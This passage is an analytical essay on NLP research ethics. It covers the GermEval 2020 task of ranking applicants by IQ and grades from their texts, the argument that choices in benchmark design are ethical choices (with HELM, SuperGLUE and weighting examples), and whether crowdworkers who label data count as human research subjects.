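Some critics at first doubted that the applicants had given their texts voluntarily. Johannßen and colleagues explain in the companion paper that all of them had agreed to the use of their anonymised data in research, that they could refuse and still apply, and that they could ask to see their data or have their personal details deleted. The published files contain no names, nationalities or other demographic details. The organisers describe the people whose texts were used in the motive subtask only as volunteers, and give no details of their consent.

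People applying for a college place may not feel free to refuse consent, whatever the form says. The organisers do not reproduce the wording of the consent, so it is unclear whether applicants knew that their answers would be published online with their test scores for use in a competition. The right to deletion is also hard to honour after publication, since the organisers released the data under a licence that lets anyone redistribute them for non-commercial purposes.

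The organisers also said that they standardised the scores to protect privacy, but anyone who knows the average and the standard deviation can reverse this, and the companion paper contains both. The average maths grade was 10.1 points and the standard deviation 2.2, so the sample applicant in the paper, whose standardised score is 0.51, had a grade of about 11.2. Yet *Ethical considerations of the GermEval20 Task 1* (Johannßen, Biemann and Scheffer), the organisers' defence of the competition, states that nobody can reverse-engineer a score from the available data. A former classmate who remembered an applicant's three grades could perhaps find the matching row, which also contains a logic score and thirty personal answers. The risk is small, but a privacy reviewer would have checked for it.

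### The dispute

The organisers sent out the first call on 4 December 2019, on a mailing list for researchers who work with text corpora. They described the task in technical terms and said little about where the data came from. The computational linguist Jacob Eisenstein replied that the field should think carefully about whether to use IQ results as data, and pointed to evidence that American IQ tests are racially biased. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the task "irresponsible/poorly conceived" and asked when and why anyone would want to predict IQ scores or school grades from text. Another subscriber, Yannick Versley, feared that the competition would lend legitimacy to tools that disguise discrimination as science.

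According to the organisers, the mailing list had about as many supporters as opponents. The argument on Twitter was harsher. Some people told the organisers to "pull the plug", others talked about petitions, and a few compared the task to Nazi eugenics.

The organisers published a statement on the Universität Hamburg website the next day. They conceded that their description had ignored the ethical issues and that IQ tests are a questionable instrument, but refused to cancel the competition. They argued that assessment centres, including the one that supplied the data, already used language technology in a crude and unscientific way, and that researchers would do more good by studying the practice than by avoiding it. They called the idea of stopping work because someone might misuse it a "killer argument against research as a whole".

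The competition format explains much of the trouble, as one passage in the statement shows. The organisers wanted to know how people's descriptions of pictures relate to their IQ scores and grades, and which features of the text matter. They decided that a correlation analysis "would not make for a good shared task". A competition needs a score that teams can try to beat, so the organisers had teams rank young people in order of merit.

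On 7 December, as the online argument was dying down, Bender published "Is there research that shouldn't be done? Is there research that shouldn't be encouraged?" The organisers changed the subject named in the task's title to "Cognitive and Motivational Style" and issued a second call, Universität Hamburg's *GermEval 2020 Shared Task*, with a long section on the aptitude test, consent and the misuse of IQ scores. On the revised web page, Universität Hamburg also encouraged teams to discuss ethics in their papers. The organisers kept the ranking subtask, in which teams had to use the same texts to reproduce an order based on grades and IQ scores.

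The organisers considered the new title far more precise, but this is doubtful. Teams had to predict a total made up of school grades and test results. Readers could at least roughly infer this from the old title, whereas "cognitive and motivational style" is a less obvious name for it than Çöltekin's "educational achievement".

The workshop took place online on 23 June 2020. According to the SwissText (2020) conference programme, the next day's session on language technology and society opened with a talk by Michele Loi, an ethicist at the University of Zurich, called "How can knowledge be harmful?" A panel on the competition followed, with Loi, Bender, two of the organisers and a Zurich psychologist. Thirty-one teams had registered for the competition and three submitted systems, two of them for the ranking subtask. Many teams drop out of uncontroversial competitions too, so the dropout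 is weak evidence of the dispute's effect. The competition never formally closed, and CodaLab's *GermEval 2020 Shared Task* page still showed the test phase as current in May 2026.

### Bias, and the reasons for building the system

In their ethics paper, Johannßen and colleagues sort the criticism into three questions: whether IQ tests are biased, why anyone should build such a system, and whether some research should be forbidden.

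On bias the two sides agreed about more than the tone suggested. The organisers accept that IQ scores reflect social background and that people have used them to do terrible things, including forced sterilisation. Their case is that implicit motives are much less biased than IQ scores or grades, and might one day replace both. They add that the college's IQ test had norms based on German high-school graduates, who resemble its applicants, and that the applicants were a homogeneous group, as a graduation photograph showed. (Whether IQ tests measure intelligence in the first place is a further question, which a later section takes up.)

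The ranking subtask weakens this defence because it used IQ scores and grades as the right answer. A system that reproduces the ranking well has probably learned whatever bias the ranking contains, while a poor match would show only that motives are a different measure, not that they are a fairer one. To show that motives could replace IQ scores, the organisers needed to compare them with an outcome that matters in itself, such as how students later did at college. Johannßen and Biemann had made that comparison in 2019 and found a weak link between the achievement motive and better college grades.

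The homogeneity of the applicants does not help the organisers' case much either. The data may contain fewer visible differences between groups as a result, but nobody can use them to find out how a system treats people from groups the data leave out. Çöltekin makes a better argument for the organisers. In a German study, teachers gave lower grades to the same essays when the name on them sounded foreign, but a minority of the teachers accounted for the difference. A system trained on many teachers' grades might therefore be fairer than the worst human graders. As Çöltekin says, that is an empirical question, and answering it would require demographic information that these data lack.

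Bender's question about use was harder for the organisers to answer, and their answers are hard to reconcile. On the task page they maintained that a finished system would have no real-world use, because a college would still have to collect the texts and the law forbids selection by opaque systems. In their public statement they had already argued that collecting the texts costs more than licensing an IQ test. But they also said that research on the aptitude test was meant to support people who make personnel decisions, and they justified the competition by citing an estimate that 69 per cent of British companies and 13 per cent of German ones use IQ tests to select staff. If employers already do this, a study of how well it works has obvious value, and it is hard to maintain that employers would have no interest in the result.

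The argument from cost applies only to answers to the picture exercise. Çöltekin says it would be interesting for later research to test whether the method works equally well on school essays or informal messages. Employers could get such texts cheaply, sometimes without the writer knowing. This is the downstream harm critics had most reason to fear, and the organisers' assurances about German law would not protect applicants in other countries.

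### Forbidden research

The organisers spend the longest part of their defence arguing that nobody should forbid research of this kind. They accept that knowledge is not harmless, but argue that almost any important finding has dual use, meaning that people can use it for good or ill. They give the example of dynamite, which Alfred Nobel intended for mining, and mainly blame its use in war on those who made the weapons. They also appeal to the marketplace of ideas, which they trace to John Stuart Mill, arguing that false claims lose out if everyone can examine them openly. On this view, Darwin's critics should have answered him instead of trying to silence him.

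Their remaining arguments are practical. Suppressing a discovery in one place achieves little, because several people often make the same discovery independently, as happened with radar. Researchers under public attack may also move to companies or the military, where outsiders cannot check their work. British intelligence had the RSA encryption method four years before academics published it.

The last of these arguments is the most persuasive here. Companies were already selling and using aptitude tests, and if university researchers left the subject alone, only people who profit from the tests would study them. The argument from inevitability is weaker. The organisers said that nobody had attempted the ranking subtask before and that they were releasing all the data in existence, so it seems unlikely that anyone else was about to make the discovery. Inevitability also reduces the benefit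 of doing the work as much as the harm, since any good results would have come anyway.

Most importantly, few of the critics' demands amounted to a ban. If the organisers had cancelled the competition, they could still have analysed the texts and published their findings. Bender's title distinguishes research that nobody should do from research that nobody should encourage. A competition encourages research by providing data, a deadline, a ranking and a publication, and by inviting dozens of groups to work on the problem. Conferences often reject proposed competitions without restricting anyone's freedom. Mill's argument also protects the critics, because saying publicly that an idea is bad is part of the marketplace of ideas. The organisers have a stronger case when they complain that some critics condemned the task after reading only its title, although the organisers chose that title.

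Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) raised the same question in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, asking whether a 2019 paper on automatic legal sentencing should have been published, who should have decided, and on what basis. The GermEval organisers in Hamburg made the decision about their own competition and then wrote the ethical assessment of that decision.

### Could anyone use the system to select people?

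Çöltekin won the ranking subtask with a correlation of 0.370. The other team, Schäfer, Idrissi-Yaghir and colleagues (2020, *Predicting Cognitive and Motivational Style from German Text using Multilingual Transformer Architectures*), reached 0.315, and later got 0.394 with a system they retrained after the competition. The organisers give their simple baseline's score as 0.192 in their results table but 0.32 in the text.

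A correlation of 0.37 is far too large to be due to chance in a group of this size, but it accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation in rank. Among the 260 applicants in the tuning data, the errors of Çöltekin's best system had a standard deviation of 83 places, compared with about 106 for a random order. The system ranked one applicant 18th whose actual rank was 235th. Çöltekin concludes that the method is "far from being applicable", even if the ranking is a good way to judge applicants.

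A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a college used such a system to reject the tenth of applicants with the lowest predictions. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about three in four of the rejected applicants would not be in the lowest tenth of the actual ranking. This makes the system indefensible as a filter, but someone might still use it, since a buyer may never see the error rate.

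The organisers concluded, more hopefully, that the results point to the psychological validity of implicit motives. This does not follow, because the winning system counted short sequences of letters and words and had no information about motives. It could have picked up vocabulary, spelling or fluency, all of which should correlate with better marks in German and English. Logic IQ, the part of the total furthest from language skills, was the hardest to predict in Çöltekin's tests, at 0.225.

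In the motive subtask, Schäfer and colleagues came first with a macro F1 of 70.4 out of 100, against 64.5 for the baseline. This result is closer to practical use, because a system that labels answers roughly as psychologists do could make the test much cheaper to run. The public argument was almost entirely about IQ, and the motive subtask largely escaped criticism.

### What a reviewer could have asked for

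The organisers mention no ethics committee in their statement, their second call or their two papers. One may have approved the original data collection, but the organisers were under pressure and had good reason to say so if it had. In the ethics paper, Johannßen and colleagues thank Loi for writing an ethical assessment and the conference committee for examining the competition's ethical impact. Of these reviewers, the conference committee came closest to having the power to stop the competition, since the conference could presumably have dropped it.

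An ethics committee might not have changed much. The Hamburg researchers had no contact with the applicants and worked with coded records, so under the American rules their work would probably not have counted as human subjects research, provided they could not readily identify who had written the texts. A committee that did review the competition would have examined the consent form and the anonymisation, but not what employers might do with the results.

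A reviewer with a broader remit could have asked for everything the organisers added after the outcry: an account of who wrote the texts and on what terms, a statement of purpose, and some discussion of how people have misused IQ scores. Writing these would have taken a few days. The reviewer could also have asked for changes that the dispute never led to, most obviously a different target. The training data were not due out until 1 January 2020, so even after the call the organisers had almost four weeks to drop the ranking subtask and keep the other, or to replace IQ scores and grades with later college results. They could also have published the consent wording and had an outsider try to identify applicants before the data went online.

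The organisers' disclosure was also incomplete. They described their own interests as strictly scientific and acknowledged that the data's suppliers had commercial ones. But one organiser, David Scheffer, taught at the college that supplied the applicants' data and had helped to develop both picture tests. This is no sign of bad faith, and his knowledge of the tests made him a natural organiser, but readers weighing the claim that implicit motives are fairer than IQ scores would have wanted to know about these ties.

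It is less clear whether a reviewer should have been able to cancel the ranking subtask. The subtask's main finding, that short texts predict grades and IQ scores poorly, is useful to anyone who wants to challenge a company selling such predictions. However, the organisers had already found a weak signal with their own baseline and could have published that result without inviting anyone to improve on it.

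## The comparison with IQ tests: are technical choices in a benchmark ethical choices?

In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) call predicting IQ scores from text, as teams did in GermEval 2020, "unscientific task framing". But a benchmark can resemble an IQ test without involving IQ. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that apparently technical choices in building a benchmark, such as which tasks to include and how to combine the scores, are ethical choices. Ethics reviewers at conferences would miss these choices because they mostly look at how researchers treat people and what others might do with the results.

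The argument starts from the premise that calling something intelligent both describes and praises it. Benchmarks have the same structure as IQ tests, since both involve choosing standard tasks, scoring performance and ranking the results. The designers of IQ tests cannot avoid relying on ethical values when they choose tasks, decide what makes a test valid, or make later choices shaped by earlier ones. The conclusion is that benchmark designers cannot avoid it either.

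Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li use "ethical" broadly, for any consideration about which actions are worth pursuing or which outcomes are worth bringing about. On that definition, a company makes an ethical choice when it tests models on invoices because it sells accounting software. The broad definition makes it easier to argue that technical choices are ethical choices, but showing that a choice is ethical in this sense does not by itself show that anyone should review it.

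### Intelligence as a thick concept

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. When we call someone open-minded, we describe how they respond to new evidence and also approve of it. Intelligence, in the sense in which one person can have more of it than another, is also a thick concept.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li take this point from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who used research on IQ to examine whether science can be free of values. Psychologists cannot find out by observation alone which abilities count as intelligent, because people apply the word to abilities they admire, and they admire different ones. Definitions of intelligence vary between and within cultures, and experts do not agree on one.

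In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a general factor, which he called *g*. Psychologists can reasonably argue that they can study *g* without deciding what counts as intelligence, because the correlations between test scores don't depend on what anyone values. But *g* accounts for at most about half of the variation in IQ scores. The rest comes from narrower abilities, such as working memory, and psychologists count and name these differently depending on the tests they use. They have also long worried that *g* itself may vary with the tests they choose.

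IQ tests measure something fairly stable that helps to predict people's education, jobs and health. Whether that something is intelligence depends partly on which abilities people think deserve the name, and more testing will not settle that. Anderson does not conclude that findings about IQ are matters of opinion, because on this view values help to determine which questions researchers ask, but evidence has to determine the answers.

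The comparison between IQ tests and benchmarks is weaker in one respect, because IQ tests rank people. For much of the twentieth century, British schools used them to sort children into longer, more academic courses and shorter, less academic ones. A low score could directly harm a child, but it does not harm a language model. Benchmarks can still harm people, but only through what others do with the systems or the scores. The worst episodes in the history of IQ testing are therefore poor evidence of how much harm benchmarks do, even if the two kinds of test have the same structure.

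### Three systems and four tasks

A worked example shows how values enter a ranking. Suppose a benchmark's designers test three systems on exam questions, computer code, the detection of abusive messages, and questions in Swahili. The scores are percentages.

| System | Exam questions | Code | Abusive messages | Swahili | Average, equal weights | Average, weights of 20, 20, 30 and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
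| A | 92 | 90 | 60 | 50 | 73.0 | 69.4 |
| B | 82 | 80 | 66 | 60 | 72.0 | 70.2 |
| C | 72 | 70 | 72 | 70 | 71.0 | 71.0 |

With equal weights, A comes first and C last. The order reverses if the designers give exam questions and code 20 per cent of the weight each and the other two tasks 30 per cent each. Let *w* be the combined weight of exam questions and code, divided equally between them. A's score is then 91*w* + 55(1 − *w*), B's is 81*w* + 63(1 − *w*), and C's is always 71. All three systems tie when *w* is 4/9, or about 44 per cent. A wins above that weight and C wins below it.

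Leaving a task out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If the designers had never thought to include Swahili, A would average 80.7 and C 71.3, and A's lead would grow from two points to more than nine. The designers could also rank each system by its weakest task, which would put C first, or by its share of head-to-head wins, which would produce a three-way tie.

More testing would not show which ranking is right. Given the same facts, a software company might reasonably choose A, and a charity that runs a helpline in Kenya would want C.

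Weights affect the ranking only when systems are good at different things. If A had the best score on all four tasks, it would win under any weighting. How often the choice of weights changes the ranking is therefore an empirical question, and recent results vary. *Position* (2026), a paper on how quickly evaluation scores go out of date, compares rankings by average score with rankings by weakest task, using public results for 54 language models. The two rankings are broadly similar (rank correlation 0.89), but no model is in the top five of both, and one model moves 21 places.

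*FinTrace* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of how well language models use software tools on long financial tasks, is a counter-example. Its overall score is a plain average of nine measures. The developers point out that six of the nine rely on a language model's judgement, so these judgements carry 67 per cent of the weight although nobody explicitly assigned it. They tried giving the six as a group the same weight as the other three, and separately tried replacing the average with the median. Each time, two systems in the middle of the table swapped places and the top seven stayed the same.

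A check like this takes little work and shows whether the weights are worth arguing about. It can't show the effect of tasks that the developers never included, which mattered more than the weights in the example above.

### SuperGLUE and HELM

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li rely most on a contrast between two older benchmarks. GLUE (2018) and its successor SuperGLUE (2019) tested what their creators called general-purpose language understanding. SuperGLUE averaged the scores from eight tasks in English. Four of these were question-answering tasks, so question answering made up half of the overall score, regardless of whether anyone considered it half of language understanding.

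*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes how such collections are put together. GLUE's creators started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and narrowed them down mainly for practical reasons, such as licensing problems and how much room the task left for improvement. The paper's title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary, and adding more would not make the claim true. Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can measure general ability, and that benchmarks should test specific tasks in a known context.

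That conclusion is too strong if it means that a finite test can never support a general claim. School exams don't cover everything either, and a well-drawn sample of tasks can be good evidence about tasks outside it. But GLUE's tasks were not such a sample, because nobody had listed the skills that understanding a language requires and then chosen tasks to represent them.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford (2022), starts from the claim that benchmarks "encode values and priorities". It describes the possible uses of a language model by task, type of text and language, then selects 16 core scenarios, favouring tasks that ordinary users would recognise, such as answering questions and summarising. It measures accuracy and six other qualities, including fairness, toxicity and efficiency, and covers 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario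 and quality. It also lists what it leaves out.

Liang and colleagues declined to combine the results into one score. They argued that one model is rarely better than another on every measure, so calling it better overall means deciding which circumstances matter more. An organisation that wants to run a model on phones, for example, should give efficiency more weight. They accepted that single numbers are useful, as gross domestic product is, but left the problem of combining results to others.

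Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li present HELM as an early example of how to do this well. It is, but being open about its choices did not remove their limitations. The list of tasks came from the subject areas of a 2022 language technology conference, which reflect what researchers already found interesting, and the Stanford group admitted that its choice of typical tasks within each area was partly subjective. The group also disclosed that it would evaluate models almost entirely in English. It mentioned Fula, a West African language with more than 65 million speakers, as one that researchers neglect, but HELM gives Fula speakers no information about which model to use.

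HELM still ranked models. According to *InstructEval* (2023), it compared them by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. Win rates don't show whether a model wins by a little or a lot. Average scores do, but they are easier to rig. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of the 57 subjects in Massive Multitask Language Understanding a developer would have to include in a model's training to put it at the top of a leaderboard. A typical model needed 44 or 45 subjects under win rates and 16 under averages. A designer choosing between the two rules has to decide whether it is worse to hide the size of the differences or to make cheating easier.

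### Values in recent benchmarks

Some leaderboards reward a quality that their users may not want. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) examines TabArena, a leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data, by adding an imaginary model that ranks the same on every dataset. Such a model can do well on several of the leaderboard's overall measures without being the best on any dataset. These measures suit someone who wants one dependable model for many purposes, but not a hospital that wants the best model for its one dataset.

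Other developers state their moral position. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes WVB, a benchmark of the moral values that appear in models' answers. Its developers favour value pluralism, the view that many values are legitimate and cannot be ranked on one scale. They therefore report the distribution of values instead of marking answers right or wrong, and leave decisions about what should change to democratic debate. They are unusually open about this, but even a purely descriptive benchmark rests on a moral view, since someone who believes in universal moral truths would want the answers marked.

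*Humanity's Last Exam* is harder to classify. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite it as an example of how benchmarks encourage a myth of human-like machines. But in the sentence they quote, its creators claim only that a high score would show expert-level performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions" and knowledge of cutting-edge science. That claim is limited, and it openly favours questions with one checkable answer. The title sounds much grander, and far more people will see it than the sentence.

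### Validity and the cost of being wrong

A test can be valid in several ways. Its content may match a good theory of what it is meant to measure, its scores may agree with those of other tests, or they may predict something outside the test. The psychologist Arthur Jensen defended IQ tests on the basis of prediction, arguing that they help predict how people will perform in larger and more important areas of life. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that "important" is a value judgement. Benchmark designers make the same kind of judgement when they decide whether scores should carry over to other languages, hospitals or roads. Many choose to consider only new examples from the same dataset.

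According to Branford and Kraft, a 2025 review of 445 language model benchmarks found that more than half used a contested definition of what they measured, or none at all. Almost half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. These are failures by ordinary scientific standards, so critics can object to them without appealing to ethics.

The most relevant philosophical argument here concerns inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* traces its best-known version to Richard Rudner in 1953. Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

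Let *p* be the probability that a system is safe, *L* the harm from approving an unsafe system, and *K* the harm from rejecting a safe one. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*L* from approval and *pK* from rejection, so approval is better when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *K*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, a probability just over 50 per cent is enough. If approving an unsafe system is 99 times worse, the probability must exceed 99 per cent. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's similar point about benchmarks, that an accuracy of 80 per cent may be good enough for identifying irises but not for deciding whether to eat a mushroom.

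Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. HELM's original table of results, with no overall winner, comes close to this. Isaac Levi replied in 1960 that scientists commit themselves to their profession's standards of evidence, such as the 5 per cent threshold in statistics, and so do not weigh the consequences case by case.

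Heather Douglas answered that values influence research before anyone has a probability to report. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, experts disagreed about whether some tissue samples were cancerous, and a cautious classification made the chemical look more dangerous than a lenient one did. Benchmark designers face the same problem when they label messages as abusive. If they count borderline messages as abuse, they reward systems that delete harmless posts, and if they don't, they reward systems that leave some abuse online. Jeffrey's division of labour fails here because users who receive only the final scores cannot undo the labelling, though they could if the designers published each annotator's judgement.

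### How early choices lock in later ones

Path dependence means that early choices make it harder to switch to alternatives later. With IQ tests, a school that gives high scorers better teaching may see them do better on the next test and conclude that the first test identified the abler children. Teachers' low expectations can have a similar effect on Black students in the United States. Akbay's *Psychometric Intelligence Research* describes a related circle among psychologists, who spent much of the twentieth century adjusting their definitions, measurements and explanations of intelligence to fit one another.

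Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that something similar happens with AI. Models that do well on popular benchmarks attract money, software and researchers, which help the next models of the same type do well. Seven of GLUE's eight tasks involved matching sequences of text, and they ask how far this helped the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The question is fair, but they don't have an answer, and they concede that nobody knows how well rival methods would have done with the same investment. A method can also become dominant because it is better, and transformers have since succeeded at many tasks that look nothing like GLUE's.

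The evidence is better for particular value judgements. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of offensive language, relies on an automated tool called Perspective to decide what counts as toxic. Branford and Kraft describe how the benchmark became the accepted standard despite the tool's known biases, and how other researchers built it into larger sets of tests. Each group had a sensible reason to use the same measure as everyone else, since that made their results comparable, but as a result one company's tool came to define toxicity for much of the field.

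### What defenders of value-free science can accept

The ideal of value-free science is narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four stages of research: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis and applying the results. Almost everyone agrees that moral and political values influence the first and last. Defenders of the ideal, such as Hugh Lacey and Ernan McMullin, want to keep these values out of the middle two.

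A defender can therefore accept much of the argument about benchmarks. Choosing to test Swahili is choosing a problem, and how well a system then answers questions in Swahili is a matter of fact. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li similarly hold that ethical values should inform the choice of tasks and standards, but that researchers should then judge the work only by considerations that bear on its truth. The remaining disagreement is about decisions in between, such as how to label a borderline message.

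Defenders can also distinguish between what is possible and what is desirable. The 2022 abstract of *Making Intelligence* claims only that value-neutral benchmarks are impossible, and the published version adds that they would not be desirable. The second claim needs a separate argument, because an ideal can be worth approaching even if nobody reaches it. Douglas gives one in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, where she argues that good scientific reasoning requires ethical values and that science can still be objective.

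The value-free ideal also helps protect results from people with an interest in them. Many benchmark scores come from companies reporting on their own products. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. The value Meta placed on good scores decided which results the public saw. Critics of value-free science need a way to condemn this while welcoming a designer who adds Swahili to a benchmark out of concern for Swahili speakers. Anderson has complained that feminist philosophers took value judgements for granted, which held back the search for criteria to separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. One plausible criterion is that values may influence which question researchers ask but must not determine the answer in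 advance.

### Disclosure or review

This does not mean that ethics reviewers should judge a benchmark's tasks and weights. Researchers also rely on values when they choose a topic, and universities rarely ask a committee to judge that choice. To justify review, one would also have to show that the choice of tasks and weights could harm people who had no say in it, that reviewers can judge it better than the designers, and that their review would improve the benchmark.

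Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li make a reasonable case that such harm is possible, but they write that nobody knows how ethics review affects the behaviour of benchmark researchers, what forms it could take, or how to make it legitimate. Reviewers also lack the knowledge to tell whether designers have dealt adequately with the risks of validity. They need many more examples like HELM before they can say with any rigour which task choices to flag and which to encourage. Path dependence is a poor subject for review because, as Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li acknowledge, it is a structural problem that calls for changes in how funders support and reward research.

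Their main recommendation is therefore that designers discuss the ethical side of their choices in the paper, its impact statement or the benchmark's documentation, so that users can pick a benchmark that matches their own priorities. (NeurIPS has moved in this direction with its 2026 requirement to state what an evaluation supports, which a later section describes.) They also make two proposals for ethics review that conferences and journals could adopt quickly.

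One proposal is to add guidance for ethics reviewers on the choice of tasks, validity and path dependence. It includes no draft, only questions about what useful guidance would look like and what might make it hard to apply. The other is to publish lists of accepted papers that deal especially well with these risks. This adapts an earlier suggestion of prizes for the best impact statements, but a list can include more papers and give designers examples to copy. Neither proposal would give reviewers a new power to reject papers. The lists are the more practical idea, because they would help to produce the knowledge that reviewers currently lack, whereas guidance written now would have little to draw on.

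Reviewers could still ask some useful questions without knowing the right answers. For the three systems above, it is enough to ask for the score on each task, the reason for the weights, and whether the ranking changes under other reasonable weights. A reviewer can do this without a view on how much Swahili should count. FinTrace's developers answered the question about other weights without being asked.

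Disclosure works well when the people who read the scores are also the people affected by the choice of software. The software company can look at the table and choose A. But callers to a charity's helpline don't choose its software and will never see the table, and if the designers left Swahili out, the charity may not realise anything is missing. A reviewer then has reason to ask whose needs the designers left out, and to request another task or a narrower claim. It would be much harder to justify letting reviewers block the benchmark, because reviewers who care about different things would choose different weights, and the comparison with IQ tests doesn't show that their weights would be better than the designers'.

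## Crowdworkers: when the people who build a benchmark count as research subjects

Every score in a ranking depends on an answer key, which someone has to write. In small projects, the researchers often label the examples themselves. For larger ones, they usually hire crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Upwork.

*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) reports that researchers had released more than 15 datasets with at least 50,000 annotations each since 2016 for a single task, answering questions about a passage of text. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) examined 6,776 papers from three leading language technology conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found 703 that used crowdworkers. Workers labelled existing data in 34 per cent of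 the tasks, judged text in 43 per cent, and wrote something new, such as questions and answers, in 23 per cent.

### Information about a worker, or only from one

Sending someone a task and collecting the answers counts as interaction under the Common Rule, so whether a crowdworker is a research subject depends on whether the answers are about the worker. Kaushik and colleagues distinguish these answers from those that come from a worker but are about something else.

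Some studies clearly have human subjects because they draw conclusions about people from what those people do. Khashabi and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers write questions from scratch and another make small edits to existing ones, to learn how to get better questions from workers. Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea asked each worker for seven truths and seven plausible lies, then examined how deception varied with age and gender. In contrast, Hovy and colleagues paid workers to mark the parts of speech in sentences, and the answers were facts about the sentences. A worker who writes questions for an ordinary benchmark may do the same task as workers in Khashabi's study, and only the researchers' purpose differs.

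Kaushik and colleagues defend this reading by comparing crowdworkers with researchers who do the same task. DeYoung and colleagues paid workers to highlight the passages that justify a label, while Zaidan and colleagues highlighted such passages themselves. If the task is the same, either the workers and the researchers are all human subjects or none of them are. Nobody thinks that researchers who label their own data are experimenting on themselves. If supplying information to a project made someone a subject, every laboratory member would be one.

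Universities don't all read the rule this way. Whittier College tells its researchers that interviewing students about cafeteria menus may not be human-subjects research, because the questions are about menus. Loyola University considers whether the researchers will publish the data and whether they interact with participants through methods such as surveys or assessments, but not what the information is about. The same benchmark could therefore need review at Loyola but not at Whittier.

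The distinction is also harder to apply to matters of judgement. Shmueli and colleagues point out that a worker who labels hate speech may reveal political views, and one who writes a story about a picture may reveal even more. They describe the status of some crowdworkers as a grey area, and warn that treating all crowdworkers as human subjects could put university researchers at a disadvantage against companies. Kaushik and colleagues nevertheless cite them as suggesting that all crowdworkers are human subjects.

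### Why machine learning strains the rule

The Common Rule was written largely with medicine in mind, where research had to be separated from treatment. There was little reason to separate research staff from research participants, because a nurse who draws blood is easy to tell apart from the patient. Crowdworkers can be staff or participants, sometimes both within a single study.

Machine learning also differs in the order of work. In medicine and social science, the same team usually chooses a question, collects data to answer it, and analyses the data, so a committee can see from the plan whom the study is about. Machine learning researchers often collect a large dataset without a specific hypothesis and publish it for others to use in answering later questions. Whether the people who supplied the data legally count as research subjects can then depend on questions that nobody had asked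 when they supplied it.

### Cyclists in photographs

Suppose a university team builds a benchmark of 10,000 street photographs to test whether software can spot cyclists. It pays 300 crowdworkers to say whether each photograph contains a cyclist, shows every photograph to three of them, and keeps the majority answer. This is research, and the team interacts with the workers, but "contains a cyclist" describes a photograph. The team also has the workers' account numbers and the time they took, which is information about them, but it uses this only to pay them. On Kaushik and colleagues' reading, the workers are assistants and the team needs no approval on their account. (The people in the photographs are a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

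A year later the team notices that the three workers disagreed about 1,500 of the photographs. It decides to find out whether workers from some countries, or the fastest workers, disagree with the others more often. Because the team is now studying the workers, they are human subjects, and the team must go to its ethics committee. The committee will probably find the study exempt, but Shmueli and colleagues stress that researchers cannot grant themselves the exemption.

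Now suppose that the team never does this analysis but publishes every worker's answers under a random number, and another team downloads the file and does the analysis. Probably nobody needs approval, because the first team didn't study the workers, and the second had no contact with them and can't tell who they are. This would change if the file contained the platform's account numbers. Shmueli and colleagues report that searching for a Mechanical Turk number could lead to product reviews its owner had written on Amazon, and that one paper printed such numbers in a figure.

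The workers look at the same photographs for the same pay in every version. In 2019, Geva and colleagues did something close to the outside analysis, using published datasets with anonymised worker numbers. They found that models trained on examples from one group of workers did not carry over to examples from another, and trained models to predict which worker had written a text. This was useful because it suggested that some benchmarks partly measure how well a model has learned particular workers' habits. But nobody had to check how the original teams had treated those workers.

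### Changing the rule

Kaushik and colleagues call this a loophole, since researchers can avoid oversight by dividing up the research without changing anything they do to the workers. They want the federal Office for Human Research Protections to explain what "about" means, and to extend the definition of a human subject, which covers cases where the investigator uses, studies or analyses the information, to cases where the investigator "releases" it. A team planning to publish data that others could use to study its workers would then need approval before collecting the data, even if it removed the names. Later users would not need approval unless they tried to re-identify someone.

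The amendment would close the gap in the cyclist example, but it would also require most teams that publish individual answers to apply for review, because almost any file of such answers can be used to study the people who gave them. Kaushik and colleagues also say, however, that committees should not automatically treat all crowdwork as human-subjects research. A team could avoid applying by publishing only the majority answers, but users would then lose the individual judgements that show how contestable a label is.

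Kaushik and colleagues describe another loophole, in which one team splits its project into two applications, one to collect all the data and another to analyse the workers once they are anonymous. This loophole looks easier to close under the present wording, because the same investigator both obtains the information and analyses it, and a committee could refuse to consider the two applications separately. They propose that committees review a whole portfolio of related studies, and that researchers return to the committee when their questions change. The second proposal matters more because, according to them, machine learning researchers often don't know their questions in advance.

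### Harm without legal status

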